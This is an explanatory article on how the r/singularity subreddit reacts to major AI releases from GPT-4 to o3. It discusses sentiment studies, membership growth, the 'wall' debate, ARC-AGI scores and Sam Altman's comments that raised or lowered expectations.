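# How r/singularity reacts to major AI model releases, and what its reactions measure

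## What r/singularity is and how its reactions can be read

r/singularity is a forum on the discussion site Reddit. Its subject is the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and then improves too fast for people to follow. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual argument: an AI system as capable as a human could do what human engineers do, including design a better AI system, and the better system could repeat the step. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the date at 2045. The same work adds that the assumptions behind this story have had little detailed investigation.

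r/singularity is a subreddit, a Reddit forum with its own subject, rules and volunteer moderators. Its rules are ordinary ones about staying on topic, being respectful and not advertising. Its statement of purpose includes a commitment to an intelligent understanding of the singularity, a prediction of superintelligence in the near future, and a call for deliberate action so that humanity benefits. That prediction makes the forum unlikely to attract a cross-section of the public. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people talk about relying on chatbots, drew its sample from r/singularity, r/Buddhism, r/spirituality and several forums for users of companion bots.

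Arguments on r/singularity about new models use a few terms that need defining. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It has no agreed test, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "highly contested topic". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The "wall" is the claim that AI progress, or the progress from larger training runs, is levelling off.

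Members submit links, images or text, and other users comment on each post and vote it up or down. Reddit's default ordering favours recent posts with many upvotes, and votes also help to rank the comments. So a visitor on the evening of a release sees what the early voters liked, which may differ from what the average member thinks. Jokes and careful tests compete for the same votes. The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, counted the labels on a small selection of the forum's posts for the month to late November 2026. It found 31 posts labelled "AI", 11 labelled "Discussion", and 20 labelled either "Meme" or "Shitposting".

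r/singularity was created in January 2008, according to *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), but about 85% of its present members joined in 2023 and 2024. It never added more than 42,000 members in a year between 2013 and 2021, by The Hive Index's figures. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by June 2023 the forum had over 955,000 members, according to *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* listed 3,809,357 in January 2026, and The Hive Index gives roughly 4.0 million in November 2026. The forum gained 1.6 million members in 2023, 1.8 million in 2024, 342,000 in 2025 and 223,000 in 2026 up to November.

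Most r/singularity members probably read and vote without posting, or do neither. Qi and colleagues' sample included AI comments from 2,674 r/singularity accounts, under 0.3% of the membership at the time. The true share of members who comment must be higher, because a keyword search catches only part of the traffic.

### Attention, direction and the expectation gap

Calling the subreddit a hype barometer means treating its reactions as a measure of excitement about AI. The phrase combines three quantities that don't always change together: attention, which is how much people post; direction, which is how favourable the posts are; and the expectation gap, which is the difference between what users expected of a release and what they found, or could actually use.

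*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) reports that posting activity and sentiment did not always move together on other AI subreddits. Around the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in January 2025, posts multiplied about nineteenfold while opinion turned sharply negative. Around OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024, posts about a mismatch between expectation and reality rose more than any other theme did at any release in the study, but the balance of positive and negative posts showed no statistically significant change.

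The expectation gap needs the most care on a forum where many users make forecasts. A reaction is roughly the result minus the expectation. Suppose three successive models score 40, 60 and 80 on a benchmark. Users expected the second model to score 45, so they celebrate when it scores 60. After seeing that 20-point jump and a few months of hints from the company, they expect the third to score 90. They are disappointed when it scores 80, even though it also improved by 20 points.

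If users merely extrapolate the last jump, steady progress brings them no surprise at all, and enthusiasm lasts only while progress accelerates. It works the other way too: after a gloomy spell a modest model can look like a breakthrough. A drop in enthusiasm is therefore what one would see if progress had slowed, but also if progress had held steady while hopes ran ahead of it, or if a strong model had launched behind a waiting list. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the forum, such as test scores, prices and the dates on which people got access. (The subtraction is crude, of course. Users also react to outages, and to losing a model they liked, and neither has much to do with a forecast.)

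Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, tried to measure the gap between what users expected of GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, and what they found. They collected 22,411 comments from four subreddits, including r/singularity, and used a program to score the sentiment of each from −1 to 1. They then subtracted the sentiment of comments about users' expectations from the sentiment of comments about their experience of the model. The result was −0.269, which indicates disappointment. This is weak evidence because only 133 comments were about expectations, compared with 3,412 about experience, and the result pools all four subreddits. The paper also lists AI models as its primary research agents, and it gives the number of user types as ten in one place and eleven in another.

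### Who is posting

A forum's average opinion can change because the mix of people posting changes, even if nobody changes their mind. This is called composition change. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 80% of veterans' posts are positive and 30% of newcomers' posts are. While only veterans post, the forum is 80% positive. Once newcomers write three quarters of the posts, the positive share is a quarter of 80% plus three quarters of 30%, or 42.5%. Someone comparing the two dates would conclude that the community had become more negative about AI, even though no veteran or newcomer had changed their view.

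The membership figures make a change in who is posting a serious possibility for r/singularity in 2023 and 2024, but a weaker one afterwards, since the forum grew by only about 10% in 2025. The mix of posters can still shift without membership growth. For example, a big release may bring in many occasional posters who are gone a week later. To rule that out, a researcher would have to follow the same accounts before and after the release and see whether their posts changed.

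Enthusiasts can also post elsewhere. Latin Times reported in 2025 that the subreddit r/accelerate began as a "pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative" to more sceptical forums, and it counted r/singularity among them, even though r/singularity's own charter expects superintelligence soon. If optimists now prefer r/accelerate, that alone would lower the average mood on r/singularity, though by an unknown amount. Moderators affect who posts more directly, by banning users. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that r/accelerate's moderators banned over 100 users who believed that they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god.

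### Measuring reactions release by release

No published study appears to follow r/singularity from one release to the next. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) is a long-run study of a subreddit for users of the chatbot, but its findings do not transfer easily to r/singularity, whose stated subject is where the technology is heading. People on r/ChatGPT write about a product they use, sometimes intimately. For example, among posts there about the chatbot's positive impact, the share concerned with mental health rose from 14% before GPT-4o to 41% after it.

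The best template for such a study is the one by Rahimzadeh and colleagues. They collected every post on 20 subreddits from October 2022 to December 2025, and had 668,063 left after discarding those that users had deleted or moderators had removed. A language model listed the AI models named in each post. If a post named only one, the language model also labelled the post positive, neutral or negative towards it. To check these labels, three people labelled 150 posts by hand. Measured against their majority verdict, the automatic labels had a weighted F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. "Positive" was the least reliable label. In the check, the majority disagreed with about a third of the language model's positive labels.

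For each release the researchers then compared equal periods before and after, known as a release window. The calculation is one subtraction for each label:

change = (share of posts with the label after the release) − (share before it)

If 30% of posts were negative before a release and 36% after, the change is +6 percentage points (pp). The change matters because the usual level of complaint is high. Over the whole period, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral, so complaints after a launch may only reflect the forum's usual rate. The balance of opinion shifted by a statistically significant amount around 17 of the 35 releases tested.

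r/singularity is not among the 20 subreddits. The researchers found their forums by searching Reddit for the names of AI companies and products, which led them to r/ChatGPT, r/ClaudeAI, r/grok and the like, and r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI alone supplied 68% of the posts. The study shows how comparable forums behave, then, and even the comparison needs care. One might expect a product's home forum to be kind to it. In fact 36.7% of the posts about Anthropic's Claude models in the Claude forums were negative, against 28.7% elsewhere. Perhaps regular users know the faults best. A forum with more spectators in it could easily react differently, and it is hard to say in which direction.

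The labelling rules would also miss much of what r/singularity posts on a release night. Rahimzadeh and colleagues instructed the language model to label benchmark news, speculation, jokes and excitement about trying something as neutral, unless the author took an explicit stance or reported a good or bad experience. That rule is sensible for studying customers, but in a community of forecasters it would probably label much of the hype neutral.

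The data also leave out comments, where much of the arguing happens. Image-only posts are missing too, which is a real loss on a forum where memes and benchmark charts are popular. AI may have written some of the posts, and the researchers had no reliable way to identify them. Each company's window depends on how close together its releases came, so the windows range from 25 days for DeepSeek to 131 for xAI, Elon Musk's company. Averaging over the longer windows hides reactions that last only a weekend. Google's window is 104 days, and the researchers note that some of the shift after its Gemini 2.5 model lasted only several weeks.

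The windows for two releases can also contain the same posts. Anthropic's window is 55 days, exactly the time between Claude 4.1 and Claude 4.5 in 2025, so the same 2,695 posts count as "after" for Claude 4.1 and "before" for Claude 4.5. A badly received model therefore lowers the baseline for its successor, which makes the successor's reception look better.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues tracked attention to generative AI by collecting 230,576 posts about it from 39 subreddits, including r/singularity, between November 2022 and June 2025. Monthly post counts peaked with the launch of ChatGPT, GPT-4 in March 2023, Meta's Llama 2 that July and OpenAI's developer day in November. They were highest in April and May 2025, around Llama 4 and Claude 4. The peaks match these events regularly enough to take seriously, though the researchers acknowledge that other factors may have affected the counts,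 and monthly totals cannot separate the effect of a launch from that of other events in the same weeks.

It is less clear how well this describes r/singularity, because the counts pool all 39 forums. r/ChatGPT contributed 109,448 posts, nearly half of the total, and r/singularity contributed 9,111, or 4%, so the pooled curve would look much the same without r/singularity. Those 9,111 posts were filtered from 77,729. The researchers kept only posts that contained an AI keyword and some body text, which excluded bare links and screenshots.

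Pessianzadeh and colleagues also labelled the posts for trust in generative AI and the companies behind it. They found trust in 31% and distrust in 26%, whereas Rahimzadeh and colleagues found nearly twice as many negative posts as positive ones. Both datasets draw heavily on r/ChatGPT and overlap for more than two years, so the choice of forums probably doesn't explain all of the difference. A likelier reason is that the two studies measured different things. Trust is a belief that the technology is reliable and competent, while the sentiment labels record a stance towards one named model. For example, someone can rely on ChatGPT every day and still post only to complain about the latest version.

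## From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, March 2023 to May 2024

Qi and colleagues made the best early measurement of opinion on r/singularity. They searched Reddit for AI keywords and collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, posted between 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 8 June 2023. A fifth of the comments (6,797) came from r/singularity, the most of any subreddit. r/technology was second with 2,440.

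The size of that lead is a little suspicious. r/ChatGPT supplied only 853 comments, yet Pessianzadeh and colleagues later collected twelve times as many posts about generative AI from r/ChatGPT as from r/singularity. Comparing comments with posts from a different period is imprecise, but the gap is so wide that the search probably favoured some forums. The sample provides some evidence of what r/singularity's commenters thought, but much less of their share of Reddit's talk about AI.

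Qi and colleagues measured sentiment by asking GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to label each comment positive, neutral or negative. They then compared its labels with those that two researchers had agreed on for 200 comments. The F1 score was 0.7, which is usable but well short of perfect. The researchers found the task hard too. Before they settled their differences, their agreement was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Labels this noisy can still support a comparison between forums if the model makes the same mistakes on each, but it might well make more mistakes on a forum with a lot of irony and in-jokes.

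In early 2023, positive comments about AI outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, as they did on r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/ArtificialInteligence and r/wallstreetbets, a forum for stock speculators. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones on r/technology, r/Futurology, r/artificial, r/aiwars and r/slatestarcodex. These results combine six months of comments, with GPT-4's release in the middle, so they cannot show whether the release changed opinions. They also cover every AI subject. Across the whole sample, comments about using GPT models leaned positive, while those about consciousness, job automation and the AI industry leaned negative, so a forum's balance depends partly on which subjects its members discussed.

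Qi and colleagues also concluded that technology forums were more polarised than others. They classed seven of the ten subreddits with the most comments as technology forums and compared them with the other three using LIWC, a program that counts words belonging to preset psychological categories. The technology forums used more words for both positive and negative emotion, but the differences were tiny. LIWC scores are percentages of all words, so the larger difference, 0.102 for negative emotion, is about one extra word in a thousand. The difference for positive emotion, 0.056, was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

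"Polarised" is also too strong. Higher averages on both counts mean more emotional language, which could occur if commenters had split into two camps or if each commenter mixed some delight with some dread. About 44% of the comments in the technology group came from r/singularity, so it strongly affects the result, but the comparison gives no separate figure for it.

### GPT-4

Before GPT-4 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to lower the high expectations for it. "People are begging to be disappointed and they will be," he said in a January 2023 interview, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces GPT-4* (2023) quoted at the launch. He complained that people expected an AGI, which OpenAI did not have.

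OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Simon Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the company's announcement that day, which described a model that accepted text and images and showed "human-level performance" on various professional and academic tests, but was less capable than people in many real situations. GPT-4 could also handle about 25,000 words at a time, up from 3,000. According to TechSpot's *As the AI race unfolds, OpenAI keeps the lead and unveils GPT-4*, anyone who paid for ChatGPT Plus or used Microsoft's Bing Chat could try it immediately, while developers had to join a waiting list. Most of the public could test it only with text at first, because image input did not reach ChatGPT until that autumn.

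The immediate reactions on r/singularity to these releases are undocumented, because no launch thread there on GPT-4, Gemini, Sora, Claude 3 or GPT-4o has a date and wording reliable enough to quote. The closest measurements come from Rahimzadeh and colleagues, who studied other subreddits devoted to AI products. They measured the following changes in the release windows for four of these models.

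| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (pp) | Change in negative share (pp) | Overall shift significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5,460 | 6,725 | −0.9 | −3.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.0 | 370 | 1,274 | −1.5 | +1.0 | No |
| Claude 3 | 88 | 634 | +4.2 | −9.2 | No |
| GPT-4o | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 | No |

After GPT-4's release, complaints became less common and the neutral share grew, but praise did not become more common. This response seems muted for a model with GPT-4's reputation, partly because of how it was measured. The windows include posts about any OpenAI model, and people on the free version of ChatGPT were still using the previous model. Excited posts about the announcement would also mostly have counted as neutral.

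Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that over the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose steadily and the positive share fell. Perhaps the novelty wore off and people learned the model's faults. But a change in who was posting would produce the same trend, as would real changes to the product, and the weekly percentages don't show which of these happened.

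### Altman's comment of September 2023

On 18 September 2023 an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples posted that AGI had "been achieved internally", meaning inside OpenAI. Most people did not believe the claim. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, some readers took it seriously because the account had predicted GPT-4's release date and had mentioned an OpenAI project called Gobi months before the press reported it. Radlib4 judged the account "a credible insider" in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*.

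About a week later Altman wrote on r/singularity that "AGI has been achieved internally." He soon edited the comment to add that he was "just memeing", and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment". An X post reproduced by DailyAI shows the edit was up by 26 September. Users on Reddit and X accused him of trolling. Will Depue, an OpenAI researcher, joined in the joke with an AI-generated picture of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips, a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity to make them.

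The remark spread more widely than the correction. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, ran the story under a headline about a human-level AI breakthrough and wrote that Altman had "confidently stated" the claim, though the article later mentioned the edit. The Algorithmic Bridge described reactions ranging from annoyance to worry to ecstasy. The same words from Jimmy Apples had mostly met with disbelief, so the response depended on who said them.

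Altman was posting in the forum whose mood outsiders treat as a verdict on OpenAI's work, which is a problem for anyone who uses r/singularity to measure hype. A company can change the forum's reaction without changing the model, by raising or lowering the expectations that users judge it against. Altman had pushed expectations down before GPT-4 and pushed them up in September 2023, if only as a joke. He would push them down again in January 2025, when he told fans on X to cut theirs by "100x", as Fortune (2025) reported.

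Altman's comment supports only limited conclusions, because he quickly withdrew it, he was repeating a line that others had started, and nobody appears to have measured how r/singularity's posts changed that week. Isolating its effect would also be difficult, because OpenAI had just announced that ChatGPT would be able to "see, hear, and speak". Comparing posts from the days before and after that update would capture excitement about both the joke and the product.

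### Gemini, Sora and Claude 3

Google introduced Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, on 6 December 2023 with a video in which the model appeared to watch a person's actions and chat about them aloud. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported that the exchange had not happened in real time or in voice. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported that Google had taken still frames from the footage and prompted the model with text. Google acknowledged in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* records that an attentive viewer took this to mean the exchange was real but sped up.

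That difference is technically important because following live video requires noticing what matters as it happens. A person who picks out the right frames and types a question about them has already done part of that task. That day, the public could try only Gemini Pro, the middle of three sizes, in Google's chatbot Bard. The largest, Ultra, followed in February 2024. People who cheered the video on the first evening were therefore cheering an ability that they could not check and that the video misrepresented.

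The figures for Gemini 1.0 show no significant shift in either direction, although some anger would be expected once the truth came out. They are poorly suited to detecting a shift because Google's long window runs into mid-March 2024. By then users had encountered Ultra and heard about Gemini 1.5, so a few bad days in December could easily go undetected. The launch did prompt more discussion, with the number of posts more than tripling.

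In February 2024, OpenAI widened the gap between showing a model and releasing it with Sora, which turns written descriptions into video. Its sample clips included two pirate ships fighting inside a cup of coffee and a man reading a book on a cloud. OpenAI's *Video loomine tekstist*, the Estonian version of its launch page, says that safety testers and some artists, designers and filmmakers got access. The page also says OpenAI published so early to get outside feedback and to give the public an idea of what AI would be able to do.

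Members of a forum about the future of AI can treat a preview like Sora's as evidence for a forecast, and can be impressed by it without using the product. But their mood could not change "after use" in the following weeks, because hardly anyone could use Sora, which was not generally released until December 2024. Rahimzadeh and colleagues left Sora out of their list of models. A separate study, *Sora OpenAI's Prelude*, found largely positive comments on r/OpenAI and r/blender, along with worries about jobs and disinformation. r/OpenAI is for the company's followers and r/blender is for users of 3D graphics software, so neither can stand in for r/singularity.

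Claude 3 was easier to judge at launch. Anthropic released it on 4 March 2024 in three sizes, and said that the largest, Opus, beat GPT-4 on benchmarks. Willison (2024) called this "a really big deal" in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release. Opus cost $15 per million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of a word) and $75 per million of output, compared with $10 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It could take in 200,000 tokens at once, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000. Subscribers could use Opus the same day, and anyone could try the mid-sized Sonnet for free.

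So users could check Anthropic's claims against their own experience within hours. The negative share in the table fell by 9.2 pp, which looks like approval, but chance could easily account for the drop because the "before" figure rests on 88 posts. A share near one half in a sample that size has a margin of error of about 10 pp either way. The sevenfold rise in posts is more reliable. A great many people began writing about Claude on Reddit in spring 2024, so a change in who was posting is also hard to rule out as an explanation for the drop.

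### GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In the demonstrations, the model spoke with an expressive voice, let people interrupt it and responded to what a phone's camera showed. Altman posted one word on X, "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI voice. In his blog post *GPT-4o*, he highlighted that OpenAI was giving a top model away free and that the model had a new voice and video mode.

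Users got the model that day without the new voice mode. Two days later, Willison (2024) pointed out in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that the release did not include the voice and image-output features. The confusion was understandable because ChatGPT already had a voice mode, and subscribers who selected GPT-4o and pressed the voice button still got the old one. It chained three models: one turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The middle model received only text, without the speaker's tone, and the system could not laugh or sing.

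The share of posts about an expectation gap rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise for any theme in Rahimzadeh and colleagues' data. In a window of 3,879 posts, that is about 750 more than the earlier rate would have produced. The share about access rose by 7.1 points, as did the share about pricing and limits. The researchers read 20 posts from each theme and found people repeatedly asking where the voice and camera features were. Some had cancelled their subscriptions because they expected free access, then did not get it. Disappointment with the model's text answers was not the main complaint.

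The balance of positive and negative posts still barely moved, perhaps partly because the labelling rule treats most questions as neutral too. For example, "When do we get the voice mode?" expresses an expectation gap but no explicit opinion. Many users were also enthusiastic about what they had seen. The share of posts that expressed feelings towards the model, or treated it as a person, rose by 8.2 percentage points, though these included arguments about a voice that the actress Scarlett Johansson called "eerily similar" to her own.

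The 19.4 pp figure is probably less exact than it looks. Rahimzadeh and colleagues divided their posts into 365 batches, had a language model propose themes for each batch, and scored each post only against the themes from its own batch. Even after merging, their list of themes included "Expectation Mismatch", "Expectation vs Reality" and "Feature Expectation Gap" alongside "Expectation Gap". The same complaint could therefore be counted under different names in different batches, which would inflate or shrink the change in any single theme. The explanation based on missing features does not depend on the exact figure, because the posts themselves, the parallel rise in posts about access, and Willison's account all support it.

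Most paying subscribers waited until September for the new voice, but OpenAI's 46-day window closed in the last days of June. The result may therefore reflect more than a first burst of impatience. On 28 June, Willison (2024) reported in *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* that a small group of users had received the voice by mistake.

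## The wall dispute, o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1, September 2024 to January 2025

Until autumn 2024, AI companies improved their language models mainly by training bigger ones on more text, a stage called pretraining. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its engineers could now also improve results by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that succeed, or by letting the finished model use more computing on each answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of either, and that the limits on this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining.

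The gains were largest on problems with checkable answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school math students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. When o1 tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%.

Subscribers could not use that model yet. In September they got o1-preview, which solved 45% of the AIME problems, and the full o1 did not arrive until 5 December. In OpenAI's own blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Anyone who tried it on an email might well have seen little improvement.

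ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to test how well a solver adapts to new tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o1-preview scored 18% on unpublished puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 14% and took about a tenth of the time.

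o1's new way of getting better results was also expensive, because each further gain in accuracy took much more computing. OpenAI's charts used a logarithmic scale for computing, so each equal step in accuracy required multiplying the computing again. If ten times the computing adds 15 points, for example, another 15 points takes a hundred times the original amount. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes the charts as showing diminishing returns.

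On the product forums that Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied, the positive share of posts about OpenAI's models rose by 3.9 percentage points after o1's release, the largest rise for any OpenAI release after GPT-3.5. The negative share fell by 1.9 points, which could be chance. o1 may not account for all of the change, since the 46 days from 12 September also include the arrival of the voice mode that subscribers had wanted since May.

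r/singularity's own reactions to o1, the wall dispute, o3 and R1 are as poorly documented as its reactions to the earlier launches. Evidence from elsewhere can show which arguments the forum's members had to choose from, but not which ones they upvoted.

### Two claims called "the wall"

In November 2024 several news reports suggested that pretraining was yielding smaller gains. According to the newsletter The Deep View, The Information reported that OpenAI's next flagship model, code-named Orion, was a small improvement compared with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. TechCentral's *Trouble ahead?* (2024), a news agency story, cited two unnamed people who said Orion had fallen short of the performance OpenAI wanted. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* considered this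 important because Sutskever was perhaps the most influential believer in scaling.

The anonymous reports are hard to weigh. Staff also told reporters that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. Some of the later disappointment may have come from hopes that this early result raised.

The limited supply of good text was a plausible reason for pretraining to slow down, though. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* describes a rule from a 2022 paper known as Chinchilla, under which a developer with four times the computing power should double both model size and the amount of training text. By the same rule, a hundred times the computing power calls for ten times the text. The Chinchilla researchers had tested the rule only on models far smaller than the leading ones of 2024.

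Altman replied on X on 14 November that "there is no wall". In *AI Quotation of the Year*, O'Toole (2024) took this to mean that AI would keep advancing towards superhuman abilities and beyond. *Scaling Laws* (2024), published on 11 December by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, dismissed many of those who said scaling was over as "part-time" forecasters.

Much of this argument confused two meanings of "wall". One is that larger training runs are yielding less, and the other is that AI progress as a whole is levelling off. The first can be true while the second is false, because developers have other ways to improve models. Suppose pretraining used to add 20 points a year to a test score and now adds 5, while reasoning methods add 25. Total progress has then risen from 20 points a year to 30, even though pretraining has slowed.

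Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, has used "wall" in both senses. Obsolete credits him with coining "deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, a claim about the whole technology behind modern AI. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, he later made the narrower argument that OpenAI had the money and every commercial reason to launch GPT-5 but still had not done so after nearly two years of anticipation. The delay is reasonable, if indirect, evidence of trouble with pretraining, but poor evidence of a general halt, because OpenAI had released o1 in the meantime.

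People often framed r/singularity's old fight as "accelerationists versus skeptics", according to *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter The Lurk Report. Those camps don't match the two claims well. A sceptic who pointed to Orion and an accelerationist who pointed to o1 could both have been right. The word's ambiguity also makes "wall" a poor search term for pessimism. Someone who wrote that pretraining had hit a wall and that reasoning models would take over was making an optimistic forecast.

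### o3 and "AGI achieved"

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, without releasing it. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, reported o3's scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 100 unpublished puzzles from the benchmark's first version, ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

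A test of 100 puzzles has a margin of error of about 8 points at that level, so chance cannot explain the jump from GPT-4o. The gain from extra computing was much smaller. o3 made six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper setup and 1,024 in the expensive one, which raised its score by 11.8 percentage points, or about 5 points for every tenfold increase in computing.

The result was strong evidence against a general wall, but Chollet also took it as support for the narrow claim. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote, adding that further progress depended on new ideas. He speculated that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning and used some kind of evaluator to guide the search.

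o3 improved on tests other than ARC-AGI too. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* lists 88% on a set of PhD-level science questions, where human experts score about 70%, and 72% on a test of real software problems, where the best score at the start of December had been 55%. The timing probably added to the excitement. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) called the model a step change as influential as GPT-4, at the end of a year that many observers had seen as one of consolidation. After weeks of talk about a wall, expectations had room to rise.

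Some people treated o3 as AGI, or nearly so. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, joked that OpenAI had announced AGI on the day his vacation started. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus quoted the joke and complained that the ARC-AGI score had led many people to conclude, wrongly, that o3 must be a step toward AGI. Nobody appears to have counted how many r/singularity threads declared "AGI achieved" that week, or how users voted on the objections in them.

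Readers could find the main objections on the first evening, many of them in Chollet's article. He wrote that he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even with the most computing power, it failed about 9% of the 400 public puzzles he tested it on, although people found those puzzles straightforward. He also reported that a combination of programs from a public competition, which used little computing power, could score 81% on a separate private set of puzzles. Those programs were nowhere near AGI, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 could not prove that a system was AGI.

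OpenAI had also trained the tested model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Developers are allowed to train on those puzzles, and the test puzzles were different. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

Cost was another problem. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) highlights that the cheaper setup cost $6,677 to run on the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. Multiplying $17 by 172 gives around $2,900 a puzzle for the setup behind the headline score of 87.5%. That score was above the 85% threshold for the competition's grand prize but did not win it. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that a winning program had to run on the competition's own servers within 12 hours, without internet access, and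 its developers had to publish the code.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed this was not the model tested in December. The released model had less computing power available for each answer, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, though its training data probably included some from the web. By then ARC Prize had introduced a harder second version of the benchmark.

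| Model | Tested | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | – |
| o3 preview, within the cost limit | December 2024 | 75.7% | – |
| o3 preview, about 172 times the computing | December 2024 | 87.5% | – |
| Released o3, low effort | April 2025 | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% |

The 87.5% and 3% scores in the table are not directly comparable, because both the model and the test had changed. On ARC-AGI-1, the score fell from 75.7% to 53%, so people who took the December score as a description of the coming product expected too much. But the released model still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o without direct training on the puzzles, so the main objections to the December result do not explain away the progress.

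The ARC-AGI-2 score bears more directly on the claim "AGI achieved". Bouchard (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, compared o3's 3% with the average person's 60% and called the result clear evidence that leading models had far less than human-level general intelligence. One commenter replied that he had a PhD from Oxford and could not solve a sample puzzle in a few minutes, and argued that a general intelligence therefore need not solve them all. The objection is partly fair, but it explains one missed puzzle better than a score of 3%. However, the test was a poor guide to how long the gap would last. Newer models had closed most of it by early 2026.

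Even the claim that o3 had met the $10,000 limit came into doubt. The December model never went on sale, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the prices of other models. In March 2025 it switched to the prices of o1-pro, a more expensive model. A commenter on Bouchard's post said this raised the estimate tenfold, which would have put o3 over the limit. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the prices of o3-pro, and its estimate for the 75.7% run is now $2,680.

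Rahimzadeh and colleagues found no significant shift in the balance of opinion on the product forums after o3's release in April. That comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 only days earlier. The researchers did not measure the reaction to the December announcement, when most of the excitement probably occurred.

### Altman's "100x" post

In January 2025, speculation turned to what OpenAI might not be disclosing. In *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, Nolan (2025) traced the rumours on X to teasers from OpenAI employees and a post by the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argued that reasoning models could produce data to train better ones, which could then produce better data. If that cycle had begun to work, OpenAI might be close to AI that improved itself.

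Altman had encouraged such hopes that month when he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The company then tried to lower them. On 17 January Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, complained about "vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved. On 20 January Altman wrote on X: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He promised some "cool stuff" but told fans to cut their expectations by "100x".

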